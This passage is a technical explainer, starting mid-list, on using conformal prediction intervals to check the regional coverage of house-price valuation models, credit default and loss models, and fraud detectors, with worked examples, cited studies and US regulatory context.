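2. Give each group an adjustable amount in dollars. A home's margin is the sum of the amounts for the groups it belongs to, so an old rural home's margin is the sum of all three.
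3. Pick a candidate price for the new home and add the home to the calibration set as if it had sold at that price.
4. Choose the amounts that minimize the total pinball loss for the 90% quantile of the errors.
5. Keep the candidate price if the error it implies is no larger than the new home's margin.

Raising the rural amount by a dollar raises the margin of every rural home by a dollar. When the loss is at its minimum, no such change can reduce it, so about 10% of rural errors must exceed their margins. The same is true for old homes and for all homes together. The fit included the new home and treated it like the others, so the chance that its error exceeds its margin is at most 10% in each group it belongs to.

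Trying every price would be slow, but Gibbs and colleagues show that a slightly trimmed version of the interval has a single cut-off, which a computer can find quickly. They also show that, if the scores vary continuously, coverage exceeds the target by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of cases. With three groups, 999 calibration homes and a rural share of 10%, rural coverage lies between 90% and 93%.

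The method still needs enough data. If the only groups are urban and rural, it gives the same result as calibrating them separately, and with only seven rural homes the interval is still infinite. Leaving the new home out of the fit would make the interval finite but lose the guarantee. In Gibbs and colleagues' simulations, an earlier method of this kind covered noticeably too few cases when the number of terms in the fit was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration cases.

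They also tested their method on data about violent crime in American communities, using 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall, but coverage was uneven across communities with different racial make-ups. The new method reached the target when they weighted communities by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. It also improved coverage in the communities where those percentages were highest, although they had not specified these communities as groups.

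For the other features, a smoothed version of the method estimates the coverage around any community. The estimates showed that the intervals would cover too few communities with older residents and too many with high incomes. For the two communities examined closely, the estimates matched the coverage on the test data. A bank could use such estimates to decide which groups to add to its list. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees for overlapping groups to groups defined by both features and outcomes, such as rural homes that sell for less than $200,000.

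### Borrowing cases from similar regions

A bank with seven rural sales may not want to wait for more. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes localized methods, which use the whole calibration set but give more weight to cases that resemble the new one.

Suppose that for a rural home, the bank gives each rural calibration case a weight of 1 and each urban case a weight of one quarter. The new home also has a weight of 1, and the bank cautiously treats its unknown error as larger than all the others. The total weight is 7 + 3 + 1 = 11. The margin is the smallest error at which the combined weight of all errors up to that size reaches 90% of the total, or 9.9. Errors up to $52,000 have a combined weight of 9, and including the $70,000 error brings it to 10, so the margin is $70,000.

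The interval is now finite, but its width depends on how similar the bank assumes the two groups are. The margin returns to $52,000 if urban homes get full weight, and is infinite again if they get a weight of one tenth. The calculation also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage among rural homes, because it relies partly on urban errors, which are smaller. According to Zhou and colleagues, a randomized version that Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber published in 2025 restores exact marginal coverage and gives a limited form of coverage near each input.

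### Auditing a region with a binomial test

Whatever method the bank uses, it can check a region's coverage by counting misses on new cases. It can't use the calibration cases for this check because it chose the margin to cover them. If the true coverage is 90% and the cases are independent, the number of misses among m new cases follows a binomial distribution with parameters m and 0.1. The validator uses this distribution to calculate the chance of at least as many misses as observed. A chance below 5% is evidence that the region's coverage is below 90%.

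If coverage is on target, the bank should expect five misses in 50 new rural sales. The chance of ten or more is only 2.5%, while the chance of nine or more is almost 6%, so the cut-off is ten. The table shows how well the test detects a real shortfall.

| New sales in the region | Expected misses | Cut-off | Chance of detection if coverage is 85% | Chance of detection if coverage is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
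| 20 | 2 | 5 | 17% | 37% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 21% | 56% |
| 200 | 20 | 28 | 68% | 99% |

A region with 20 new sales will therefore usually pass even if the intervals miss twice as often as they should. The validator should report the number of cases with the result, since "no evidence of low coverage" means little for a small region.

If the validator tests ten regions, each test needs the same stricter 0.5% false-alarm rate as the tests of the ten postcodes. With 50 sales per region, this raises the cut-off from 10 misses to 12. Unusually few misses suggest that the region's intervals are wider than necessary.

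A region can fail the test even if the bank calibrated it correctly. If the bank used 100 calibration cases, the region's actual coverage might be 85% through bad luck. Future cases will still have too many misses, so the bank should recalibrate with more data either way.

### Training a model to predict the misses

Conformal Prediction Assessment (CPA), which Zhou and colleagues propose, looks for uneven coverage without the list of regions that the binomial test needs.

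1. Divide the data in half, and use the first half to build the model and its intervals.
2. Label each case in the second half 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Train a classifier to predict this label from the features, then adjust its probabilities to match the observed frequencies.
4. Repeat with several random splits (they use five) and average the estimated probabilities.

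The result is an estimated coverage for each home. Zhou and colleagues summarize these estimates with the Conditional Validity Index (CVI), the average distance between estimated and target coverage. In the opening example, 80% of homes are 5 points above the target and 20% are 20 points below it, so the CVI is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. Half of this comes from coverage that is too low and half from coverage that is too high. Zhou and colleagues report the two parts separately because low coverage is a safety problem, while high coverage only makes the intervals less useful.

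The first test of CPA used simulated data, where the true coverage could be calculated for every case. In each of four settings, CPA used 2,000 cases to rank nine ways of building intervals by how even their coverage was. Agreement with the true rankings, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.90 in two settings and between 0.78 and 0.80 in the other two, where extreme errors were more common.

A logistic regression classifier ranked the methods badly in a setting with complicated relationships between features, because it can only separate covered from missed cases with a straight boundary. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining more flexible models and using at least about 800 cases. At 90% coverage, half of those cases would include only about 40 misses, so the classifier has few to learn from.

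On nine real datasets, including 13,932 home sales in Miami, the average gap between estimated and observed coverage was typically below one percentage point. This doesn't show that the classifier found the weak regions, because one that gave every home a 90% chance of coverage would also match the observed average. A more demanding check is to use CPA to choose among methods and then look for the part of the feature space with the lowest coverage on new data. The methods selected with CPA did consistently well on this measure, while some of the alternatives did extremely badly on a dataset of health spending.

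The bike-rental results show how a validator could use CPA. Constant-width intervals covered close to 90% of cases overall, but CPA showed that they covered too few during peak commuting hours, and the observed misses followed broadly the same pattern. Scaled errors and CQR both reduced the shortfall, and CQR had the steadiest coverage across the day. These results are consistent with the wide rush-hour intervals in PiML's demonstration. Rentals are hard to predict at those hours, so constant-width intervals miss too often and intervals that can vary in width become wide.

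Once the validator has described a weak region in words, a binomial test on new cases from that region can confirm it.

### Wrong intervals and uncertain outputs

Low regional coverage and a wide interval require different responses. Suppose 200 more rural homes sell and, with the constant margin of $52,000, 29 of the sale prices fall outside their intervals, one more than the cut-off of 28. The rural intervals are too narrow, and a loan officer who relied on them would underestimate the risk. The bank can fix this by recalibrating the intervals, without changing its valuation model.

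Suppose only 19 prices fall outside the scaled margin of $70,000. These intervals are wide but have the right coverage. The model's predictions are uncertain for rural homes, and more calibration won't make the intervals much narrower. To narrow them, the bank would need a better model or more informative features. Otherwise, it could lend more cautiously. Recalibrating the first set of intervals would correct their coverage by widening them, which would leave the bank with the same options.

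A validator should therefore check coverage in each region before interpreting a map of widths. Checking new sales would reveal the problem with the upside-down map of the 19 homes, because its urban intervals would almost never miss the sale price, while its rural intervals would miss it for about one home in seven.

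## What did the method show about models that estimate house prices?

Many lenders value homes with an automated valuation model (AVM), a statistical model that estimates a home's sale price from its location, size and other recorded features. An appraiser who visits the home often values it accurately, but a bank can't send appraisers to thousands of homes every time it updates its records. AVMs can also make valuations cheaper and faster, according to *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), a US rule published in the Federal Register. In the same document, experts at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) estimated that up to about 10% of the banks the agency supervises used an AVM for mortgage decisions covered by the rule. They believed that small banks used them less.

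A wrong valuation harms a lender mainly by distorting the loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the home's value. Suppose a bank lends up to 80% of a home's value, and its AVM values a home at $400,000 with a 90% interval of plus or minus 16%. A loan of $300,000 is 75% of the estimate, so the bank approves it. If the home is worth only $336,000, the lower end of the interval, the same loan is 89% of its value. If prices then fell by 10%, the home would be worth $302,400, barely enough to repay the loan before selling costs. With a 16% margin, only loans of up to 67% of the estimate stay within the 80% limit across the whole interval.

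### The Oslo apartments

The 16% margin is realistic for apartments in a large city. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with locally weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) found about the same margin in Oslo, using 26,362 apartment sales from 2016 and 2017. The average price was 4.28 million Norwegian kroner (NOK), or about $385,000. The code is public, but the data, which came from Eiendomsverdi, Hjort's employer, are not.

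The data contain 16 features of each apartment, including its size, age, floor, number of bedrooms, coordinates, city district and distance from the coast. Some entries are unreliable. If nobody recorded whether a building had an elevator, it is listed as having none. The highest floor listed is 99, although no building in Oslo has nearly that many floors.

AVMs also lack information that buyers care about. Hjort and colleagues mention the floor plan, interior quality and exterior design. The price may also depend on the weather around the day of the open house, or on how people bid. For a model without these features, their effects are outcome noise, like the farmhouse wells in the earlier example.

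An early version of the study compared three price models on the full data. Boosted trees came within 10% of the sale price for about 61% of apartments, random forests for about 62%, and linear regression for about 50%. In a later version, a boosted-tree model that also used the month of sale came within 10% for 71% of apartments and within 20% for 94%. Half of its errors were below NOK 240,000, or about $22,000.

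### Weighting errors by distance

The later version compared four nonconformity scores, including CQR. Another was the plain absolute error, which gives constant-width intervals when the whole city is calibrated together. A third divided that error by the model's price estimate, so that expensive apartments get wider intervals. The fourth divided it by a difficulty estimate from a regression on the apartment's size and the month of sale. Hjort and colleagues fitted this regression to training errors, which tend to be too small, and kept it simple to limit overfitting.

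They combined each score with several calibration methods, which differ only in how much weight they give each calibration apartment when setting the margin for a new apartment. The table gives the weights from the early version.

| Calibration | Weight of each calibration apartment |
|---|---|
| Whole city | 1 for every apartment |
| District (Mondrian) | 1 in the new apartment's district, 0 elsewhere |
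| Distance | 0.84 at 400 metres, 0.5 at 800 metres, 0.06 at 1.6 kilometres |
| Neighbourhood | 1 within a kilometre, 0 beyond |
| Features | Higher for apartments that a random forest groups with the new one |

The distance weights follow the formula exp(−d²/η), where d is the distance and η controls how quickly the weight falls. Two neighboring apartments on opposite sides of a district boundary therefore get almost full weight in each other's calibration, which isn't possible when calibrating by district.

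Hjort and colleagues explain the benefit of weighting with a bound that Rina Foygel Barber and others published in 2023. If the weights are fixed in advance, coverage falls short of its target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution would change if that case swapped places with the new one. Suppose dᵢ is 0.02 for 500 nearby apartments and 0.10 for 8,000 distant ones. With equal weights, the shortfall could be as much as 9.5 percentage points. If the distant apartments get no weight, the limit is 2 points. Nobody knows these distances in practice, so the bound helps to explain the method but can't tell a bank which weights to choose. Giving most cases little weight also leaves fewer to determine the margin.

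### Coverage and width across the city

Overall coverage was close to 90% for every combination of score and calibration. The price-scaled score gave the narrowest intervals, with a median width of about 32% of the sale price, or about 16% on each side, regardless of calibration. Constant-width intervals were the widest, although local calibration narrowed them.

The average price is above NOK 5 million in the northwestern districts and around NOK 3 million further east. This difference is enough to make the coverage of constant-width intervals uneven. Suppose half of the homes cost NOK 5 million and half cost NOK 3 million, and percentage errors follow the same bell curve for both groups, with 90% of them below 16%. A single margin of NOK 660,000 then gives 90% coverage overall, but only about 83% for the expensive homes and 98% for the cheaper ones.

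Hjort and colleagues map and chart the coverage of the actual districts and summarize it by the mean absolute coverage gap, the average distance between an area's coverage and 90%. Constant-width intervals calibrated on the whole city generally had the largest gap. District calibration had the smallest gap across districts, but this comparison favours it because the test used the same boundaries as the calibration. When they divided the map into a 20 × 20 grid instead, distance and neighbourhood calibration did better. CQR had a much smaller gap than constant-width intervals even when calibrated on the whole city, and local calibration barely reduced the gap further. The later version concludes that CQR is generally the best choice.

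Some of the gap is due to chance. If a third of the sales are in the test set, as in the early version, the 15 districts have about 590 test apartments each on average. Even if true coverage were 90% in every district, the mean absolute gap would be about 1 percentage point. A grid cell would have only about 22 test apartments, and chance alone would produce a mean gap of about 5 points. A bank that maps its own coverage should calculate the gap expected from chance before treating a dark patch as a weakness.

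The narrowest intervals are not the most useful for finding weak regions. With whole-city calibration, the price-scaled score gives every apartment the same margin as a percentage of its estimated price. A map of these margins in kroner therefore shows only the pattern of estimated prices, and a map in percentages shows the same value everywhere. Calibrating the same score separately in each district gives each district its own percentage, which a validator can compare directly with the others. If the margin is 12% in one district and 24% in another, the model is about half as precise in the second, whatever homes cost there.

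Hjort and colleagues also suggest using local calibration as a diagnostic. If it improves coverage, either the price model is misspecified or the score doesn't account for a geographical pattern in the errors. A validator could therefore calibrate both locally and globally and find the districts where the margin changes most. To learn which explanation is right, the validator would still need a challenger model or new features.

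### Simulated prices

Nobody knows the true relationship between features and prices in Oslo, so Hjort and colleagues also simulated prices for the real apartments. In the early version, the average price was a linear function of the features, and homes close together tended to have similar errors. They estimated from the Oslo data that the strength of this link halved about every 170 metres. They ran the simulation ten times, each with 6,000 apartments split equally between training, calibration and testing.

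All the methods had overall coverage within the range that chance would produce. Linear regression and a spatial regression, whose form matched the process used to simulate the data, had the narrowest intervals and smallest errors.

The simulation also gives a rough idea of how much of the error was noise. The root mean squared error was 1.33 million kroner for boosted trees and 1.25 million for the spatial regression, so the model of the correct form had a squared error only about 12% lower. Most of the remaining error is noise, so the intervals would stay wide even if the bank found the right model. But the simulated market was much harder to predict than the real one. Boosted trees came within 10% of the price for only 25% of the simulated sales, so noise may make up a different share of the error in actual Oslo sales.

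In the later version, the noise was the same everywhere, increased from one corner of the city to the opposite one, or formed patches that did not follow district boundaries. As with the real prices, district calibration gave the most even coverage across districts. These patterns would also be a good test for a map of interval widths. With uniform noise, for example, a correct map would show the same width everywhere, so any apparent weak region would be a false alarm.

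### Other studies of house prices

Earlier researchers had applied conformal prediction to home prices, including sales in London, San Francisco and Norwegian municipalities. Anthony Bellotti designed nonconformity scores in 2017 to make the intervals narrower, and Zhe Lim and Bellotti proposed the price-scaled score in 2021. Hjort and colleagues report that both studies found the intervals well calibrated for several kinds of machine learning model, but that neither study weighted errors by location.

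João Bastos and Jeanne Paquette found in 2024 that CQR gave roughly even coverage across ranges of the features. This agrees with the Oslo result, although they did not test weighted calibration.

Hjort also worked on the Norwegian study, *Clustered conformal prediction for the housing market* (2024), with Jonathan Williams and Johan Pensar. Many municipalities have too few sales to calibrate separately, so the method groups them and calibrates each group together. A bank could do the same with its rural counties if its model's errors are similar across the counties in each group.

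Intervals can also fail if a bank uses them only for certain homes. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) tested this on 4,251 house prices, building 90% intervals for homes selected because their prices appeared to exceed a threshold. Ordinary conformal intervals missed the prices of far more than 10% of the selected homes, and many of the missed prices were high. The paper's method, which applies the same selection to the calibration cases, kept the miss rate at the target. A stricter general correction also met the target, but its intervals were wider. A bank that looks at AVM intervals only for its largest loans is making a similar selection, so it should calibrate on homes selected the same way.

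### The American rule on AVMs

Six federal agencies issued the rule in August 2024. It took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's notice *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). The rule applies to companies that make mortgages or package them into securities when they use an automated valuation model (AVM) to value someone's main home for a credit or securitization decision.

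These companies must have policies and controls designed to meet five standards. *Quality control standards* in eCFR, an online version of federal regulations, lists them as a high level of confidence in the estimates, safeguards against manipulated data, an effort to avoid conflicts of interest, tests and reviews of random samples, and compliance with laws against discrimination.

None of these standards requires an interval, a confidence score or any other particular measure of uncertainty. "High level of confidence" has no number attached, unlike the 90% in conformal prediction. AVMetrics, a company that tests AVMs, asked the agencies to add guidance on a universal confidence score. Another comment recorded on GovInfo asked for standard scores and reports, and one wanted fixed requirements for testing, validation and confidence. The agencies decided that lenders of different sizes needed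 flexibility and that detailed requirements would soon be out of date.

A lender could therefore use conformal intervals or other evidence to show that it meets the first standard. Random sample testing, the fourth standard, is a weak check on small regions. If 5% of the homes a lender values are farms, a random sample of 200 valuations will contain about ten farms, too few to detect anything but a very large problem. The lender would have to deliberately sample more farms to detect smaller ones.

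The rule doesn't cover AVMs that a bank uses only to monitor mortgages it has already made. It also excludes AVMs that licensed appraisers use in their own appraisals or that lenders use to review a completed valuation. A bank could find a weak region while revaluing its whole portfolio each quarter, and the rule wouldn't apply to that revaluation.

The FDIC's past examinations are weak evidence that banks handle AVMs well. Examiners flagged a need to improve how a bank used or managed AVMs in only 44 of nearly 22,000 examination reports from June 2011 to June 2021. The FDIC took this as a sign that practices were satisfactory, but many of the banks probably had no AVM.

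### Forecast standard deviation and confidence scores

AVM vendors already report measures of uncertainty. The best known is the forecast standard deviation (FSD), an estimate of how widely the AVM's percentage errors spread for homes like the one being valued.

Many vendors also give confidence scores on their own scales. *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (Dohnert, 2025) gives the example of three vendors that rate the same valuation as "92", "B" and "High". MISMO, the mortgage industry's standards organization, released a common score in 2025 to replace these. It runs from 0% to 100% and is based on the chance that the estimate is within 10% of the home's market value. MISMO's Jonathan Kearns told Dohnert that lenders could use it instead of FSD, whose complicated calculations have discouraged wider use.

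If percentage errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an FSD can be converted into the other measures. The table shows the conversions for a home valued at $400,000.

| FSD | Chance of being within 10% | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | plus or minus $33,000 |
| 10% | 68% | plus or minus $66,000 |
| 20% | 38% | plus or minus $132,000 |

Real errors may not follow a bell curve. In Oslo, 71% of the boosted-tree estimates were within 10% of the sale price. A bell curve that matches this figure has a standard deviation of about 9.5% and would put 3.4% of estimates more than 20% away from the price, but the actual share was 6.2%. A lender that relied on the bell curve would therefore underestimate how often large errors occur, and these errors distort a loan-to-value ratio the most. Conformal prediction avoids this problem because it takes the margin from past errors.

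A bank can calibrate conformal intervals on its own sales and check them itself, while a vendor calculates FSD by its own method, with no guarantee of coverage. But a constant conformal margin is less informative about individual homes than a good FSD, which varies by home.

The bank can combine them by using FSD as the difficulty estimate in the scaled score. For each home that has sold, it divides the AVM's absolute error by the product of the AVM's value and the FSD. It should use the value and FSD issued before the sale, because the vendor may later add the sale price to its training data. With 999 sales and an alpha of 0.1, q is the 900th smallest of these scores. If the FSDs are right and errors follow a bell curve, q will be about 1.64, and the 90% interval for a $400,000 home with an FSD of 10% will be plus or minus $66,000. If q is 2.1, the interval will be plus or minus $84,000.

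Calculating q separately for each region shows where the vendor's figures are least reliable. If q is 1.6 for urban homes and 3.2 for rural ones, and each is based on enough sales, an FSD of 10% on a farmhouse means about as much uncertainty as an FSD of 20% on an urban home. A lender that applied the same FSD limit to both would accept much riskier valuations for rural homes.

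## What does the method show about credit default and loss models?

A bank can compare its estimate of a home's value with the sale price, but it never observes the probability of default (PD) that a credit model estimates, only whether the borrower repays or defaults. Conformal prediction can still produce a set of possible outcomes for each borrower, but with the usual nonconformity score, that set adds no information beyond the PD. Interval widths are more informative for models that predict a numerical outcome, such as loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.

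### Prediction sets for Taiwanese credit cards

A chapter of an online textbook, *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores*, uses public data on 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, about 22% of whom defaulted. It trains boosted trees on 15,750 customers, calibrates on 5,250 and tests on 9,000. The score is one minus the predicted probability of the true label, and with alpha set to 0.1, the threshold q is 0.739. The prediction sets contain the true outcome for 89.6% of the test customers and average 1.219 labels.

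None of the sets was empty, so this average means 1,973 customers, or 21.9%, got both labels. The other 7,027 got one label, which was wrong for 935 of them, about 13%. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses are among the customers with one label, whose sets look certain.

A prediction set includes "repays" if the probability of default (PD) is at most 0.739, and "defaults" if the PD is at least 0.261 (1 − 0.739). The customers with both labels are therefore those with a PD between 0.261 and 0.739, and the bank could have listed them without conformal prediction. The textbook opens with two applicants who both have a PD of 0.07, one similar to the training data and one from a region of the data where the model has almost no information. Both applicants get the same set, which contains only "repays".

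PiML doesn't use conformal prediction for yes/no models. For now, it calculates the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the PD after a calibration step. This is the standard deviation of a yes/no outcome with probability p, so it also depends only on the PD.

| PD | Set at q = 0.739 | Square root of p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | {0} | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | {0} | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | {0, 1} | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | {0, 1} | 0.46 |
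| 0.80 | {1} | 0.40 |

Most loans have a PD well below one half, where PiML's measure rises with the PD. A map of its "unreliable" cases is then largely a map of risky borrowers. The measure can even point the wrong way. If a borrower's true chance of default is π, the expected squared error of the estimate p is

π(1 − π) + (p − π)².

The first term is outcome noise and the second is the model's error. PiML's formula estimates the first term on the assumption that the second is zero. Suppose the model gives a group of borrowers a PD of 5% when 15% of them will default. PiML's measure is 0.22 for this group but would be 0.36 if the model had correctly given a PD of 15%, so the error makes the group look more reliable.

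Noise alone can produce many sets with both labels. If every borrower had a PD of exactly 22%, and the model predicted this, the set {0} (no default) would be right 78% of the time. To reach 90% coverage, the bank would have to give both labels to about 55% of borrowers, even though the model's PDs were already correct. For this reason, Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, argues that covering a noisy yes/no label is not a meaningful goal and that the probability is the better target.

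A lender also needs the probability of default (PD) to decide whether to make a loan. If a loan earns $1,000 when the borrower repays and loses $9,000 when the borrower defaults, the lender breaks even at a PD of 10%. At a PD of 25%, it loses $1,500 on average, yet the Taiwan prediction sets give that borrower {0}, the label for no default. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, that the link between a coverage guarantee and a decision maker's goals is unclear.

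Adaptive prediction sets did worse, giving all 9,000 customers both labels. The textbook used the version without random numbers, in which the score is 1 whenever the true label is the less probable of the two. If that happens in more than 10% of calibration cases, the threshold q is 1 and every set includes both labels. The textbook calls this a slight increase in set size, although sets with both labels are the largest possible.

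### Misses that fall on defaulters

The 935 misses may be split very unevenly between customers who repaid and customers who defaulted. About 1,990 of the 9,000 test customers defaulted. If every miss was a defaulter, the sets failed for 47% of defaulters even though overall coverage was near 90%. The textbook doesn't report the split, but a customer who repaid counts as a miss only if the PD was above 0.739, which is probably rare. If 400 customers had a PD that high and a fifth of them repaid, the other 855 misses would be defaulters, or 43% of all defaulters.

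Calibrating by customer group doesn't solve this. The textbook calibrated four education groups separately and got coverage of 91.0%, 89.3%, 89.4% and 79.3%. The last group was the smallest, with 28 misses among 135 test customers. Even allowing for its small calibration set of about 79 cases, chance would produce a shortfall this large less than 2% of the time. But the textbook split its data at random, so chance is still the most likely explanation.

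The threshold for that group, 0.145, is more informative than its coverage. It gives an empty set to anyone with a PD between 0.145 and 0.855, and it covers a defaulter only if the model gave a PD of at least 0.855. These sets are empty because the model was right more often than alpha requires, whereas the textbook treats an empty set as a sign that the data have changed. The bank could therefore reach its coverage target while missing almost every defaulter. Many loan portfolios have this problem. With a default rate of 3%, a bank could give every borrower the set {0} and have 97% coverage.

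The remedy is to calibrate by label, using separate thresholds for past defaulters and past repayers.

1. Among calibration customers who defaulted, sort the values of one minus the PD and find the threshold q₁ at the usual rank.
2. Among those who repaid, sort the PDs and find q₀ in the same way.
3. For a new applicant, include "defaults" if one minus the PD is at most q₁, and "repays" if the PD is at most q₀.

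The rank argument now applies within each label, so at least 90% of defaulters get a set that includes "defaults". If q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.40, applicants with a PD below 0.10 get {0}, those above 0.40 get {1}, and the rest get both labels. An applicant with a PD of 0.20, who got {0} in the Taiwan example, now gets both. Suppose 40% of applicants get {0} and the overall default rate is 22%. The {0} group should then include at most a tenth of defaulters, or 2.2% of all applicants, so no more than about 5.5% of that group should default.

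Alpha can also differ by label. *Class-wise confidence for debt prediction in real estate management* (Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau, 2021) adapts this kind of calibration for social landlords, who want to avoid sending staff to tenants wrongly predicted to fall into debt. A bank would usually worry more about missing defaulters, so it might set alpha to 5% for defaulters and 20% for repayers.

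*Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) tested calibration by label on three models at four values of alpha. Coverage of the rare illicit cases ranged from 86.6% to 99.8% and consistently met or exceeded the target. Overall coverage stayed within about four percentage points of the target.

Calibration by label fixes the coverage of defaulters, but the sets still depend only on the PD. To learn about a region, the bank would have to calibrate each label separately there and compare the thresholds with those of other regions. A q₁ of 0.98 in one region and 0.85 in another means that more of the first region's defaulters had very low PDs. That might be a fault in the model, but a sound model also gives low PDs in a region where few people default. The comparison also requires at least nine defaults in each region to get a finite threshold at an alpha of 0.1. At a 2%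 default rate, the bank would need about 450 borrowers in a region to expect that many.

### Fraud models

Fraud is rarer than default, which makes both problems worse. In *A New Approach to Detecting Insurance Fraud*, Yang and Hong (2025) tested full conformal prediction on 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. Their nonconformity score is the distance between a payment's features and the average features of payments with the same label. They calibrated both labels together and tested on a quarter of the data, with these results.

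| Alpha | Frauds passed as valid (of 115) | Valid payments flagged (of 71,087) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20 | 14,130 | 19.87% |
| 0.15 | 24 | 10,552 | 14.85% |
| 0.10 | 34 | 7,023 | 9.91% |
| 0.05 | 49 | 3,449 | 4.91% |

The total error is below alpha every time, and Yang and Hong call the performance excellent. But passing every payment unchecked would have given a total error of 0.16%. A lower alpha also let more frauds through, because almost all the alarms came from empty sets, which occur when a payment fits neither label well enough. At an alpha of 0.1, 7,076 payments got an empty set and only 28 got the set {fraud}. Lowering alpha makes it easier for a payment to fit the "valid" label, so fewer sets are empty and fewer payments are flagged.

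An autoencoder, a neural network that flags payments it can't reconstruct well, caught 120 of 138 frauds in a different test sample, with 1,965 false alarms. Yang and Hong reply that nobody can know in advance which autoencoder setting will give a chosen error rate. That is true, but their method controls the error rate across all payments, most of which are valid. A bank cares more about the share of frauds it misses, which calibration by label would control.

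Large prediction sets can expose a model that cannot separate the labels at all, even if they don't locate its weak regions. The second dataset in Yang and Hong, of Spanish insurance claims, shows this. With informative features and an alpha of 0.1, no claim got both labels. When Yang and Hong kept only six features that had almost no correlation with fraud, about 90% of claims got both.

Calibrating by label is difficult when there are few known frauds. With 20 frauds and an alpha of 0.1, the threshold is the second-largest score. If the model gave two of those frauds a probability of 1%, q₁ is 0.99, and every payment with a fraud probability of at least 1% keeps the "fraud" label. With 200 frauds, 19 scores lie above the threshold, so two frauds with such low probabilities barely affect it. *Temporal Graph Prototype-conditioned Conformal Prediction for Fraud Detection* (Chen, Gong and colleagues,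 2026) identifies this problem as a main reason why prediction sets for fraud are so large.

They also found that calibrating on similar or nearby cases, which helped with apartments in Oslo, can backfire here. Fraudulent transfers are often surrounded by legitimate ones, so the model's errors on a fraud's neighbours are a poor guide to its errors on frauds. Their method learns typical patterns of fraudulent and normal activity, gives more weight to neighbours that match them, and scores each transaction by how much it differs from those neighbours. On four benchmarks, including simulated bank payments, it reached the target coverage with smaller prediction sets than earlier methods.

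### Intervals for the PD itself

An interval for the probability of default (PD) could separate the textbook's two applicants, for example 6% to 8% for one and 2% to 25% for the other. But without further assumptions, no such interval can be both useful and valid for an individual. Barber proves that if no two borrowers have exactly the same features, any interval that covers the PD 90% of the time in every possible population must also cover the 0 or 1 outcome 90% of the time.

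A bank can't tell from its data whether everyone in a population has a 22% chance of default, or 22% of people are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay, because it sees each combination of features at most once, with a single outcome. A valid interval for a person's probability of default (PD) therefore has to allow for the second case, where every true PD is 0 or 1, so it usually has to reach one of those ends. Barber's formula gives the shortest possible average length, which more data can't reduce. At an alpha of 0.1, it is 77 percentage points if everyone's PD is 22%, and 25 points if everyone's PD is 5%.

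The bank can check PDs much better for groups of borrowers. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) studies calibration when a fixed rule sorts cases into groups, as a bank's rating grades do. If 20 of 400 borrowers in a group default, a standard 95% interval for the group's average PD runs from 3.1% to 7.6%. If the model's average PD for them was 2%, it probably understated their risk. This tests a region directly and finds faults that set size misses. The interval assumes that defaults are independent, so it is too narrow if one recession or one employer's closure caused many of them.

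Venn-ABERS, a relative of conformal prediction, gives each applicant two probabilities of default. It fits a curve that converts the model's output into a default rate twice, once as if the applicant had repaid and once as if the applicant had defaulted. If the curve puts the applicant in a group with 99 past borrowers, seven of whom defaulted, the two results are 7% and 8%. With nine past borrowers and one default, they are 10% and 20%. The gap is narrower when more past borrowers had similar outputs, but it isn't a confidence interval. Seven defaults among 99 borrowers are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

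*Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification in Bankruptcy Risk Modeling*, a study from Ruhr University Bochum, applied Venn-ABERS to data on 347,283 German companies from 2010 to 2023. It compared logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, training each on earlier years and testing it on later ones. The models ranked companies well, but their PDs were only modestly accurate. Giving bankruptcies extra weight in training, a common response to their rarity, badly distorted the PDs without making the models much more accurate. Counting each bankruptcy ten times would turn a PD of 2% into about 17%. Venn-ABERS improved every model's PDs and corrected the distortion caused by the extra weight. In a simulated market of competing lenders, using its probabilities and intervals substantially changed lending, defaults and profits.

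Standard Venn-ABERS uses only the model's output, so any two applicants with a PD of 0.07 get the same interval. A validator who wants to compare regions has to run it separately in each one.

In *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025) get intervals that do vary with the features. They train a second model to predict the first model's probability and put a conformal interval around that prediction. They use the intervals to find examples from which a customer would learn the most about how the first model makes its predictions. The guarantee covers the first model's output, not the true probability of default. If a bank's model predicts 5% for borrowers who default 20% of the time, an interval from 4% to 6% is still valid.

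### Loss given default

LGD is a number that the bank eventually observes, so all the methods for varying interval width apply. The textbook recommends CQR because LGD varies much more for some kinds of collateral and some ranks of debt than for others. Its demonstration reached 90.8% coverage, but it used 5,000 simulated cases whose outcomes can be negative or exceed 1, so the demonstration shows that the code works but gives no evidence about LGD.

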